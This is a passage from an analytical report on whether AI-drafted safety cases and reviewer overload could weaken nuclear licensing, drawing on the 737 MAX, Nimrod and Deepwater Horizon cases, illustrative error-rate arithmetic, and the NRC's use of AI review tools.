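FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the association was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. The researchers corrected their data but maintained that there was still a link. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. This supports the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it, because Carpenter led both studies.

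Even if the association is real, haste may not be the only cause. A drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review and may also be more dangerous. But if that explained the association, drugs approved after the deadline should have safety problems too. The original figure of 5.5 is too uncertain to use in planning. The bunching of approvals is easier to accept, and it could happen at any agency that reports how often it meets its deadlines. An NRC specialist with an open question in month 17 of an 18-month review has a reason to settle it that did not exist in month 10.

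### What the regulator did not see in the 737 MAX

Giving each reviewer more hours would not help if nobody compares the important documents with each other. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor had activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to them, according to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. Earlier that year, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. FAA flight-test staff knew about these changes, but key certification engineers told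 the Inspector General that they did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, examined the certification in 2019. It found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function, and that extensive, fragmented documentation made it difficult to judge whether the aircraft met the requirements. It also recommended that the FAA check whether its office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists.

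The crashes are an imperfect example of overload, because a regulator with plenty of staff can also be deceived. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the case does show how one part of an agency can learn of a change while the people who need to reconsider the safety analysis do not.

The same could happen with the cooling tank. One NRC specialist might review the heat exchanger, another the containment structure and a third the test program. Each could approve an accurate chapter while assuming that someone else had compared the plate with the wall. AI drafting could reduce this risk if it updates every chapter affected by a design change. But it could also copy the same outdated value into every chapter, and reviewers could then mistake the chapters' agreement for confirmation that the value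 is correct.

### How many errors get through?

Suppose that a draft written by people contains 100 safety-relevant errors and reviewers find 90 percent of them. Ten errors escape. An AI-assisted draft of the same application contains only 50 errors, but the reviewers are overloaded and find 70 percent, so 15 escape. The draft is twice as good and the approved document is worse. All these numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The general rule is:

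Escaped errors = errors in the draft × (1 − detection rate)

The break-even point is the detection rate at which the new draft lets through as many errors as the old one:

Break-even detection rate = 1 − (old errors ÷ new errors) × (1 − old detection rate)

For the draft with 50 errors, the break-even catch rate is 1 − (100 ÷ 50) × 0.10, or 80 percent. If the number of errors halves, reviewers can miss twice as large a share of them and still let the same number through. The table gives the break-even rate for other drafts, each compared with the original 100 errors and 90 percent catch rate.

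| Errors in the AI-assisted draft | Detection rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 150 | 93% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 25 | 60% |
| 10 | 0% |

If AI removed nine errors out of ten, the approved document would be no worse even if nobody reviewed it. With a more modest improvement, to a draft with 75 errors, the detection rate could fall by only about three percentage points before the approved document became worse.

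The effect also depends on how many errors reviewers caught before. If they had been finding only 60 percent, 40 of the old draft's 100 errors would have escaped. A new draft with 50 errors would let the same number through at a detection rate of 20 percent. A regulator that used to miss many errors therefore gains from better drafts even if its detection rate falls sharply, but a small fall can leave a regulator that caught nearly everything worse off.

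The court and patent studies suggest how far detection might fall, on the pessimistic assumption that every lost reversal or rejection was a missed error. The judges' reversal rate fell four points from 10 or 13 percent, so they overturned 30 to 40 percent fewer rulings. On Frakes and Wasserman's larger estimate, patent examiners would have granted about 54 percent of applications instead of 68 if they had all had a GS-7's hours. The 32 percent they actually stopped was therefore about 30 percent below the 46 percent they would have stopped with those hours. If nuclear reviewers caught 30 percent fewer errors, detection would fall from 90 percent to 63, and about 18 errors would escape from the draft with 50. If only a third of the lost reversals or rejections were missed errors, detection would be 81 percent, just above the break-even point.

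Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors without being overloaded, because AI may remove the easy errors first. Suppose the old draft has 100 errors, of which 80 are easy, such as features of the wrong reactor type, and 20 are hard, like the condensate return. Reviewers find 95 percent of the easy errors and 70 percent of the hard ones, so they miss four easy errors and six hard ones. The AI-assisted draft has 20 easy errors and 30 hard ones, perhaps because the tool copies bad inputs that an engineer would have questioned. Equally skilled reviewers now miss one easy error and nine hard ones, so the share of errors they catch falls from 90 percent to 80 percent.

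Reviewers still miss ten errors despite the better draft, and the errors that remain are mostly hard ones. If a heavier workload then cuts detection of the hard errors from 70 percent to 53, reviewers miss 15. A regulator that tracked only its overall detection rate would see it fall from 90 percent to 70 and might blame its staff for the whole drop, even though half of it came from the change in the drafts.

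These figures are for one application. If faster drafting also doubles the number of applications from eight a year to sixteen, the number of escaped errors still doubles at break-even, from 80 a year to 160. Each plant is as safe as it would have been, but twice as many plants have ten undiscovered errors each.

### Does this carry over to nuclear review?

Lack of time favors approval in patent reviews and court appeals, because a patent examiner who cannot explain in time why an application fails has to grant it, and a lower court's ruling stands unless the appeals judges find a reason to overturn it. The law instead requires a nuclear applicant to demonstrate safety, so a reviewer who runs out of time should in principle withhold approval or ask another question. The NRC turned down Oklo's application, for example, because it was missing information.

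In practice, the default can shift toward acceptance. The reviewers in the 1971 audit who accepted an applicant's analysis of unproven equipment had the same legal power to refuse. A deadline adds pressure to accept, and AI drafting could add more because the applicant would always have an analysis to offer.

Nuclear reviews also take far longer than patent examinations, which average 19 hours. The NRC spends tens of thousands of hours on a reactor application. The last hours of a long review probably find fewer errors than the first, so halving it may do less harm than halving a patent examination, depending on which work is cut. A specialist whose time for the cooling system falls from 200 hours to 100 still has far more time than a patent examiner, but may skip the comparison between the plate and the wall.

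Several groups check a nuclear application, and none of the studies captures this well. If the applicant's engineers, the NRC's specialists and the advisory committee each independently missed 30 percent of the errors, only 2.7 percent would get past all three. This is the best reason to think that nuclear review can withstand some overload. But if heavier workloads raise each group's miss rate to 40 percent, 6.4 percent of errors get through, more than twice as many. The committee will also stop examining many routine matters, leaving only two groups to check them. If each missed 40 percent of the errors, 16 percent would get through.

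The layers are also not fully independent, because applicants and regulators can share the same methods, as they did before the emergency cooling tests. If ten of 100 errors rest on an assumption everyone shares, three layers with a 30 percent miss rate let through those ten plus two or three of the other 90. Adding reviewers or lightening their workload barely changes this number unless someone uses the extra time to question the assumption.

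It therefore seems reasonable to expect nuclear reviewers to miss more as their workload grows, but not to estimate how many more from the court or patent figures. The patent study deserves the most weight, because its reviewers are also technical specialists who read long documents under a quota, and because it shows which checks they dropped. It also suggests that experience helps, since examiners who stayed at one grade became stricter again, but many of the NRC's most experienced people have just left.

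Nuclear regulators will find it especially hard to notice that their reviews have become worse. A drug's dangerous side effects can appear within a few years, once many patients have taken it. The 737 MAX first crashed less than two years after it entered service, after thousands of flights. But a passive cooling tank may go decades without a 72-hour loss of power, and every uneventful year looks like evidence that the review was good enough. Tests before operation, like the heat-up test that the NRC required for the Levy plant, can expose some errors early. But such a test would reveal the condensate problem only if it measured how much water the real wall returns, and a reviewer would have to think of the wall to request that measurement.

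## Which known weaknesses of safety cases does AI drafting worsen?

Reviewers work from the argument that the applicant supplies, however much time they have, and safety engineers have complained about the quality of those arguments for decades. Critics say that writing a safety case becomes a paperwork exercise, that authors set out to prove what they already believe, that the reasoning has gaps, and that companies copy each other's text. These problems all arose without AI, so it is fair to compare AI drafts with the safety cases that people have actually written, some of which were very poor.

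### Paper safety and the loss of a Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe hot enough to ignite it. This danger dated back to the original design and to modifications from the 1960s onward.

The aircraft already had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated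 the safety case as a form to fill in.

Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, gave the nuclear industry more detail in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Nimrod safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the fatal one. It did not deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fuel met the hot pipe. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew it existed. The parties signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

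The Nimrod safety case was an extreme example of a common problem. Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen's rail inquiry had heard similar complaints years earlier, about needless detail, reliance on outside experts and audits that focused on paper trails. Defenders of safety cases regard the Nimrod as an exception. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats it as malpractice, essentially a failure to disclose known hazards, and assumes that competent management would prevent a repeat. (An assurance case is a safety case broadened to cover other properties, such as security.)

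Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. That December, Haddon-Cave said the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

The speech lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. The table shows the likely effect of AI drafting on six of them, inferred from how the tools work.

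| Haddon-Cave's complaint | Likely effect of AI drafting |
|---|---|
| Too long and repetitive | Worse, because extra pages cost almost nothing |
| Obscure language | Better, because a tool can rewrite and summarize |
| Minor hazards get as much attention as major ones | Worse, if the tool fills every heading of a template to a similar depth |
| Describes the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age | Better, but only if someone gives the tool the maintenance records |
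| Too little input from operators and maintainers | Worse, if a quick draft replaces meetings with them |
| Sits on a shelf after approval | Better, because the team can regenerate it after a change |

A drafting tool might have helped with the 40 percent. It can compare a list of hazards with a list of completed actions and print the gaps, as Everstar's tool listed missing information in the DOE demonstration. But it can just as easily fill each gap with a plausible paragraph, whereas a blank entry at least shows the next reader that the work is unfinished. People who already think the aircraft is safe have little reason to ask for the list of gaps. AI drafting therefore does most harm in organizations that already treat the safety case as paperwork, because it lets them produce a convincing document without finishing the work.

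### Setting out to prove that the plant is safe

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage it. She defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People whose job is to make that argument will look for support and usually find some, even for a dangerous system. In the cooling tank example, an engineer who has to show that the tank lasts 72 hours will look for tests in which the water came back, while one who has to find out how the tank could run dry is more likely to look at the wall.

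*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's, and sets out a method to answer them. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Leveson doubts that review can fix the problem. In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson described a new air traffic control standard that a long list of American and European experts had written and vetted. Leveson's team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis, and its authors had pulled probabilities "from thin air", particularly for human behavior. "Review will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate," Leveson wrote. Leveson preferred rules that require companies to do specific tasks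 such as hazard analysis.

Peter Ladkin, another engineer on the list, asked why the specialists who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. A related message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies give the same evidence for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases, and that its author sees no systematic bias among the assessors. These are the impressions of experienced people, who would find it hard to notice a bias that their whole profession shared. Ladkin also wrote before the 737 MAX crashes, although deception and scattered documents complicate that example.

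Rushby accepts that authors are biased and proposes that they and their reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt that a conclusion follows from its support. For the tank, one defeater would be "the real wall might return less water than the plate did". Rushby notes that people are much better at criticizing other people's arguments than their own, so motivated outsiders should take part. Rushby also thinks a positive argument has to come first, because critics need a detailed account of how the system is meant to work to ask good questions about it.

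AI drafting can worsen the bias through both the prompt and the search. A prompt that asks how the plant maintains cooling for 72 hours will produce an explanation of how it does. Since the software retrieves passages that resemble the prompt, a report on successful condensation tests would rank high. A construction note about water dripping from welds uses different words and would probably rank lower, so the model might never receive it. A human author can miss the note too, but might remember hearing about it from a colleague.

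The same tools also make criticism faster. An engineer can ask for 20 ways the tank could run dry and get them in a minute, while a workshop of specialists might take a day. Even if 19 of them are dismissed, the exercise is worthwhile if the other leads somebody to inspect the wall. AI drafting could therefore reduce confirmation bias if applicants routinely used the tools this way. But regulators ask applicants to demonstrate safety, so the obvious way to use the tools is to ask for an argument that the system is safe.

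### Holes in the reasoning

Arguments can also fail when every fact in them is true. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them separately searched three real safety cases for logical fallacies, then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Part they examined | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 29 |
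| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a single system | 2 pages of diagrams | 14 |

In the vertical separation case, the most common problem was support that was irrelevant to the claim. The case included four reasons for claiming direct evidence of the validity of flight crew training. Only one concerned validity. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified, which could all be true of a bad course.

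The argument about the whole airspace covered each region separately and left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in different regions. Greenwell and colleagues call this mistake "fallacious composition". Their list of 33 fallacies also includes "oversimplification", in which the author cites results from a model without showing that the model matches the real system. The condensate return error fits this description, with the laboratory's steel plate as the model of the containment wall.

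The counts do not give an error rate for safety cases in general, because Greenwell and colleagues picked three cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and two of them were preliminary. The study judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. The waste storage case also suggests that a careful team can avoid most fallacies.

The disagreement between the two readers is more worrying for reviewers, because a single careful reader can evidently miss a lot. In the vertical separation case, one found 15 fallacies and the other 18, and only four appeared on both lists. All four involved irrelevant support, mostly from an inference that recurred throughout the document and that one reader stopped marking after the first few times. They did not agree on any of the 13 fallacies of other kinds that they found.

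AI models learn to write partly from documents like these, so they may well reproduce the same habits. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) observes that models produce statistically likely text, which tends to sound plausible. The three irrelevant points about flight crew training sound plausible because they are on the right subject and in the right tone.

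One weak claim can greatly reduce the chance that a safety case holds. Rushby gives a rough calculation for a case that depends on ten independent claims. If each is 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90 percent. If one of them drops to 50 percent, that chance falls to 46 percent. Human authors sometimes reveal a weak claim by writing about it vaguely or defensively. AI drafting can remove this clue by describing all ten claims with the same assurance.

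Rushby warns that such estimates are crude, and they should not go into a license application. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of quantifying confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. Advocates of these methods usually offer a worked example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

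### NASA looks for the science behind the buzz

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) kept hearing that AI could write or assess safety arguments. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they investigated these claims to find out "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

According to Guerra and Khlaaf's summary of the NASA report, Graydon and Lehman reviewed the literature and found no substantiated evidence that language models could properly generate safety arguments or parts of them. No study had compared the costs of different ways to write or assess an argument, or measured how automation affects the people who must supervise it. Graydon and Lehman warn that automation changes what people do instead of removing them, and that the change "might set the human up to fail".

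In the NASA report, Graydon and Lehman also reject the idea that further training on safety documents would solve these problems. They argue that a tool which generates similar-sounding text cannot be expected to produce defeaters that reflect new knowledge about how safety arguments go wrong. This seems too strong as a general limit on AI. Finding the condensate defeater, for example, requires no new knowledge, only a comparison of two documents, and a model given both could well make the connection.

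The report dates from March 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Even then, a lack of evidence that they could write sound arguments did not prove that they couldn't. But better models do not fill the gap in the evidence on costs and supervision, which requires studies of people at work.

Parasoft, which sells software for testing safety-critical systems, replied that models are useful for drafting as long as their users "constrain them to verifiable sources". The company has a commercial interest in this answer, but the constraint works well for facts. It works less well for reasoning, because each of the three irrelevant points about flight crew training could have cited a genuine document.

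### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and started an oil spill that lasted nearly three months. BP's spill response plan for the region, which the federal regulator had approved, listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the animals a spill might affect, although none of them live in the Gulf. The presidential commission on the disaster found in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that BP had copied about half of the relevant appendix from government websites, apparently without checking whether the material applied to the Gulf.

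At a congressional hearing that June, Representative Edward Markey said that the response plans of five major oil companies, including BP, were 90 percent identical. All five had been prepared with the same contractor. Three plans besides BP's mentioned walruses. Two gave a telephone number for the same wildlife expert, who had died years earlier.

The regulator also worked fast. The law gave it only 30 days to act on an oil company's exploration plan. On April 16, BP submitted its procedure for temporarily closing the well, and the regulator approved it the same day. The commission later criticized this procedure for adding unnecessary risk, though a quick approval can be reasonable for a routine change.

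BP's mistake of planning to protect walruses harmed nobody, but it suggested that neither the company nor the regulator had read the page carefully. The recovery figures were a more serious problem. The plan said BP could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, several times the well's daily flow, but the government estimated that skimmers collected only about 3 percent of the spill.

Current AI models have information about where walruses live, so an AI-drafted plan for the Gulf would probably leave them out. It might well keep the stated recovery capacity, taken from the company's own documents and properly cited. The plan would be slightly more accurate and much less likely to arouse suspicion. A good drafting tool adapts boilerplate to the new site whether or not anyone has reconsidered the substance.

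The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little of it making the system safe. AI could in principle free those employees to do the safety work, but a company could choose to cut the staff instead, and the paperwork would look the same either way.

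### One mistake in twenty applications

Four of the five oil companies listed walruses in their plans, probably because they had all used the same contractor. A few popular drafting tools could spread mistakes through nuclear applications in the same way, since they may run on the same model, follow the same template or search the same public library of earlier applications. If one approved document in that library contains the 90 percent condensate return figure, the tools may present it to later applicants as an established fact.

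Suppose 20 applicants write their documents independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of making a particular mistake. On average, one application contains it, and the chance that five or more do is about 0.3 percent. Now suppose all 20 use the same AI tool, which has a 5 percent chance of putting the mistake in every draft and otherwise puts it in none. The average is still one application, but the chance that five or more contain the mistake rises to 5 percent, and in that case all 20 do. The same hidden flaw in 20 plants is much worse for a regulator than a flaw in one, because the regulator may have to shut them all down at once.

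Shared mistakes can also be easier to find. If 20 teams review applications independently and each has a 30 percent chance of catching the mistake, at least one will almost certainly catch it. The regulator can then alert the other applicants, and the tool's supplier can correct every later draft. But if reviewers settle the question on the first application and check only that later ones match, as the NRC planned for the 2007 wave of applications, the chance of catching the mistake stays at 30 percent.

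Reviewers also lose the chance to learn from disagreement when applicants use the same tool. If four applicants with similar cooling tanks assume returns of 60, 75, 85 and 90 percent, a reviewer will ask why they differ. If one tool gives all four the same figure of 90 percent, the agreement looks reassuring but adds no evidence.

Shared sources of error predate AI, since contractors, reactor vendors and trade associations already supply common text and methods. A shared AI tool can even be an improvement if its supplier tracks corrections better than a contractor would. The new risk comes from scale, because unrelated companies with different designs and engineers could share the same source of error without knowing it.

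### Does the operator learn anything by writing?

Guerra and Khlaaf's main objection to AI drafting is that it can give a company a safety case without the understanding that should lie behind it, even if the draft contains no errors. In their view, engineers come to understand a plant by identifying its hazards, comparing ways to control them and working out why the chosen design is safe, and the safety case records what they have learned. A principle in British nuclear regulation likewise requires companies to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" through systematic assessment.

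Guerra and Khlaaf cite two sample prompts from a Microsoft presentation on nuclear licensing. One asks the model to describe an image from a license renewal application. The other asks for a table like an existing one, "but for the project in Pennsylvania". They say that anyone who needs this kind of help is not qualified to work on a license. That may be unfair to a sales demonstration, since an expert could request the same table to save typing. But the tool responds the same way to an expert and an unqualified user, and a reader can't tell from the finished table which of them requested it.

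In his 2025 slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield distinguishes people who produce good safety cases because they struggle from people who produce them despite struggling. If the struggle is what makes the case good, a tool that removes it also removes the benefit. For example, an engineer who spends two days failing to justify the 90 percent figure has learned something important about the tank. If the struggle is mostly with formatting, cross-references and finding old reports, AI can remove it without reducing safety.

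Both kinds of struggle surely occur, but nobody knows in what proportion. Bloomfield, who helped develop the modern safety case, does not reject the tools. The slides suggest that engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but may eventually have to justify working without it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, report that researchers have hardly studied whether the money and effort companies put into safety cases would do more good elsewhere, so the evidence is too thin to settle the question. The main investigation relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Some critics think detailed mandatory standards would work better. A fair test is difficult because few companies share their safety cases, hardly any would pay to do the same work twice, and the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare.

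In 2020, before applicants had tools that could draft a whole chapter, Habli and colleagues called for research into whether safety cases work and, if so, how. They raised the possibility that writing a case by hand helps engineers understand their system better, and that automation would remove this benefit. If a safety case is valuable mainly for what engineers learn by writing it, a company that drafts with AI could file an excellent document and still lose most of the value. AI drafting would preserve nearly all of the value if it comes mainly from organizing information for the regulator.

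A useful small experiment would have two groups of engineers prepare the same chapter, one with AI and one without, then answer questions about the plant from memory. No one seems to have done this yet.

The strongest reply to Guerra and Khlaaf is that many operators never wrote their own safety cases. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who had little practical knowledge of an aircraft and might never have seen it, but who produced large amounts of paper from back offices. Secretaries at some consulting firms prepared safety cases by following a standard format. A senior railway inspector told Cullen's inquiry that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". These accounts support Guerra and Khlaaf's view that the operator has to do the thinking, but they also show that AI drafting often destroys less understanding than it would if operators had been writing their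 own cases.

AI could bring some of the work back in-house. A small reactor company that used to hire consultants because it lacked writers could have its own engineers draft the safety case with AI and argue about it, which would teach them more than receiving a consultant's finished report. AI tools can also keep a number consistent across chapters and cite its source, as the best of the Idaho drafts did, while tired people do both badly. But the engineers would need time to question the draft, and a company that bought the tool to save labor may not give them that time.

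Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that the drafts are too inaccurate to use, but this argument has held up less well. They cite a 2024 OpenAI study in which the company's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50 percent on short factual questions, along with reports from spring 2025 that newer models hallucinated more. Better models have since replaced those. The questions also tested recall, while a drafting tool can look up the plant's documents. Guerra and Khlaaf then compare the scores with the 95 to 99 percent reliability that they say nuclear systems need, but quiz scores and equipment reliability measure different things.

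Their point about checking is stronger. They expect that checking AI text thoroughly enough to counter automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it) would take engineers longer than writing the document themselves. They cite an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025. Better tools may have reversed that result for programmers, but programmers can run their code to see if it works, and engineers can't test a safety case that way. Idaho's analysts expected to save half the writing time, but neither side has timed engineers checking a full safety analysis to the standard a license requires.

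### What a polished application used to tell reviewers

A well-written application used to be some evidence that the company behind it was capable. Writing clear chapters with consistent numbers took months of skilled work, and a company that could do this was more likely to have competent engineers and good records. Reviewers are not supposed to judge an application by its polish, but a busy reviewer could reasonably use it to decide where to look harder.

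AI drafting weakens the hint, and some invented numbers show by how much. Half of all applicants are strong and half are weak. Without AI, 80 percent of strong applicants and 20 percent of weak ones write polished documents. A reviewer who picks up a polished application can work out the chance that it comes from a strong applicant:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20) = 80 percent

With AI, 95 percent of strong applicants and 90 percent of weak ones write polished documents:

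0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 percent

The reviewer started with even odds and has learned almost nothing.

A review team might receive 20 applications, ten of them weak, and have time to examine only ten in depth. Without AI, ten applications are rough, and eight of those are weak, so a team that concentrates on the rough ones examines eight of the ten weak applications. With AI, only one or two are rough, and the team has to fill the remaining places from polished applications that look alike. On average, it examines about five of the ten weak applications, hardly more than if it had chosen at random.

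Losing the hint has one benefit. Without AI, two of the ten strong applicants wrote rough documents, perhaps because they were small companies with good engineers and no technical writers, and this attracted unnecessary scrutiny. Drafting tools help these companies present their work properly.

Polish was never a completely reliable sign of a good safety case either. Haddon-Cave says consultants made safety cases long partly to justify their invoices and partly for the "thud factor" when the document landed on a desk. On a slide headed "Driving on thin ice", Bloomfield asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" One possible answer is that a rough report can show where its writers were unsure. Someone who writes "we could not explain the scatter in the condensation tests" has shown the reviewer where to start. If an AI editor smooths that sentence away, the text becomes more readable,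 but the reviewer loses that starting point.

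## Can regulators keep up by using AI to review?

AI can speed up regulators' reading as well as applicants' writing. A language model can go through a 12,000-page application in less time than a specialist needs for one chapter. The NRC already uses AI for some review work, and a proposal from Argonne National Laboratory would let AI agents settle most questions between the agency and applicants.

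### What the NRC's tools do

The NRC's main tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that it launched in August 2025. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. Staff can choose whether to use it.

The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, an inventory from January 2026, has four entries. The agency was using SimplifAI, which is meant partly to preserve institutional knowledge as staff leave, and Microsoft's Copilot, which handles routine office work. It was still preparing or testing the other two, which are a government service that gives access to several models, and commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop that the four entries combine many separate uses, most of them still pilots.

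*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a presentation by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, gives the most detailed account of AI in an actual review. A power uprate is a request to run an existing reactor at higher power. Each review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 NRC branches, and the agency wants to finish in under 12 months. The NRC set up SimplifAI "companions" for this work, each combining standing instructions, a curated set of documents and prepared prompts.

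The project manager's companion summarizes the application and checks for required elements during the acceptance review. It can also sort the technical sections into three bins and give a reason for each choice, following the NRC's graded approach, which matches the depth of review to the subject. The technical reviewer's companion compares the application with precedents, checks it against questions the NRC asked earlier applicants, and finds the relevant parts of the plant's existing license. When Nakanishi spoke in September 2025, staff were still testing prompts on current applications.

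Searching past questions could be very valuable. The NRC's 2014 question about the AP1000's heat exchanger is on the record, so an AI companion could raise it for every later plant with a similar cooling tank, even after the engineer who wrote it has retired. Comparing applications with precedents is less useful for finding new problems. If an approved application contains the 90 percent condensate return figure, a new application with the same figure will match it, so the comparison won't flag it.

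Sorting sections by how much review they need could do the most harm, because a section wrongly marked as low priority gets less attention and reviewers are unlikely to return to it. People make this kind of mistake too, as they did when they put the relief valve in the wrong category before the Three Mile Island accident. An AI tool that gives a fluent reason for each choice could make such a mistake harder to notice.

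The NRC says that AI does not replace professional judgment or legal interpretation, and Nakanishi says that a human must stay in the loop. These limits are sensible, but they don't specify how much of the AI's output a reviewer should check. In autumn 2025, the NRC listed rules of behavior for generative AI among its tasks for the next 12 months.

The NRC plans to expand its use of AI. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) schedules an AI tool for acceptance reviews and a trial of AI agents for 2026. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) extends these plans to license renewals, environmental reviews and advanced reactors that repeat an earlier design. In it, the agency promises performance indicators in seven categories, including productivity, adoption and public confidence, but none for the quality of reviews. The NRC's Inspector General lists assessing the impact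 of AI among the agency's main challenges for fiscal 2026.

*NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agency's new strategy is due soon. *Super Intelligence* (NRC, 2026) explains that an executive order of September 29 led the agency to start replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its publications. The new term refers to the same tools, but readers looking for the strategy may need to search for it under that term.

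### Has AI cut months from reviews?

On June 25, 2026, Sall said that AI was shortening the NRC's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC does not appear to have published measurements to support this. It has published planned and actual review times, which the table lists along with the year the staff finished each safety evaluation.

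| Review | Planned | Actual | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 construction permit | 21 months | 18 months | 2023 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 construction permit | 14 months | 10 months | 2024 |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 months | 21 months | 2024 |
| NuScale's second design | 24 months | 22 months | 2025 |
| Kemmerer construction permit | 27 months | 18 months | 2025 |

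The first four reviews ended before SimplifAI existed, so the NRC was finishing reviews early without it. The Kemmerer review overlapped with SimplifAI for about four months, but Finan credits much of the time saved to parallel reviews. AI may well have saved time on other reviews since then, particularly power uprates, but an early finish alone isn't enough to show that it did.

Caroline Carusone, who became the NRC's chief AI officer in June, was more cautious in September. Wilkinson reports that Carusone said the agency was "exploring" AI in licensing. Carusone also said the agency would like to hear a year later, for example, that "a technical reviewer found relevant information faster". That would be an odd goal if AI had already cut months from reviews, although the savings might have come from a few pilots.

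The NRC could measure SimplifAI's effect on review time. It completes hundreds of license amendment reviews a year, enough to assign some at random to reviewers with SimplifAI and some to reviewers without it, then compare the hours. The hours would not show whether the faster reviewers had missed more problems.

### Agents that settle the routine questions

Argonne's proposal, which Dave presented in May 2026, would change the review itself, in which each formal question or audit can involve a long wait. AI agents would act as intermediaries between the applicant and the NRC and resolve exchanges that raise no "blocking" issue. They would draw on the NRC's document library and use a common protocol for messages between the two organizations. More serious matters could still go through a formal request for additional information.

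Dave projects savings of 65 percent in time and up to 77 percent in labor. The presentation also compares NuScale's seven years and $500 million with a projected 15 months and $28 million, but going from seven years to 15 months would save 82 percent of the time. The 65 percent figure is probably based on the length of NuScale's formal review, which is a fairer baseline. That review took about 43 months, and cutting it to 15 would save 65 percent.

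On the last slide, Dave extends the savings to all federal paperwork, which he says costs $426.5 billion a year, and estimates a total saving of nearly 1 percent of US GDP. One percent is roughly $300 billion, so agencies would have to cut paperwork costs by about 70 percent. This is an ambition, and the licensing projections also seem closer to an ambition than to trial results. Dave's technical example uses sensor data from an Argonne test facility with a deliberately introduced error, which a program can diagnose from the physics. A program has much less information to use when it must decide whether a smooth steel plate is a fair model of a containment wall.

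The case for the proposal rests on Dave's finding that 95 percent of interactions in past reviews had no blocking issues. It is plausible that most exchanges are routine, since many of the AEC's questions in 1971 were only requests for missing information. But the presentation does not define "blocking" in writing or describe the other 5 percent, which could include nearly all the questions that matter to safety.

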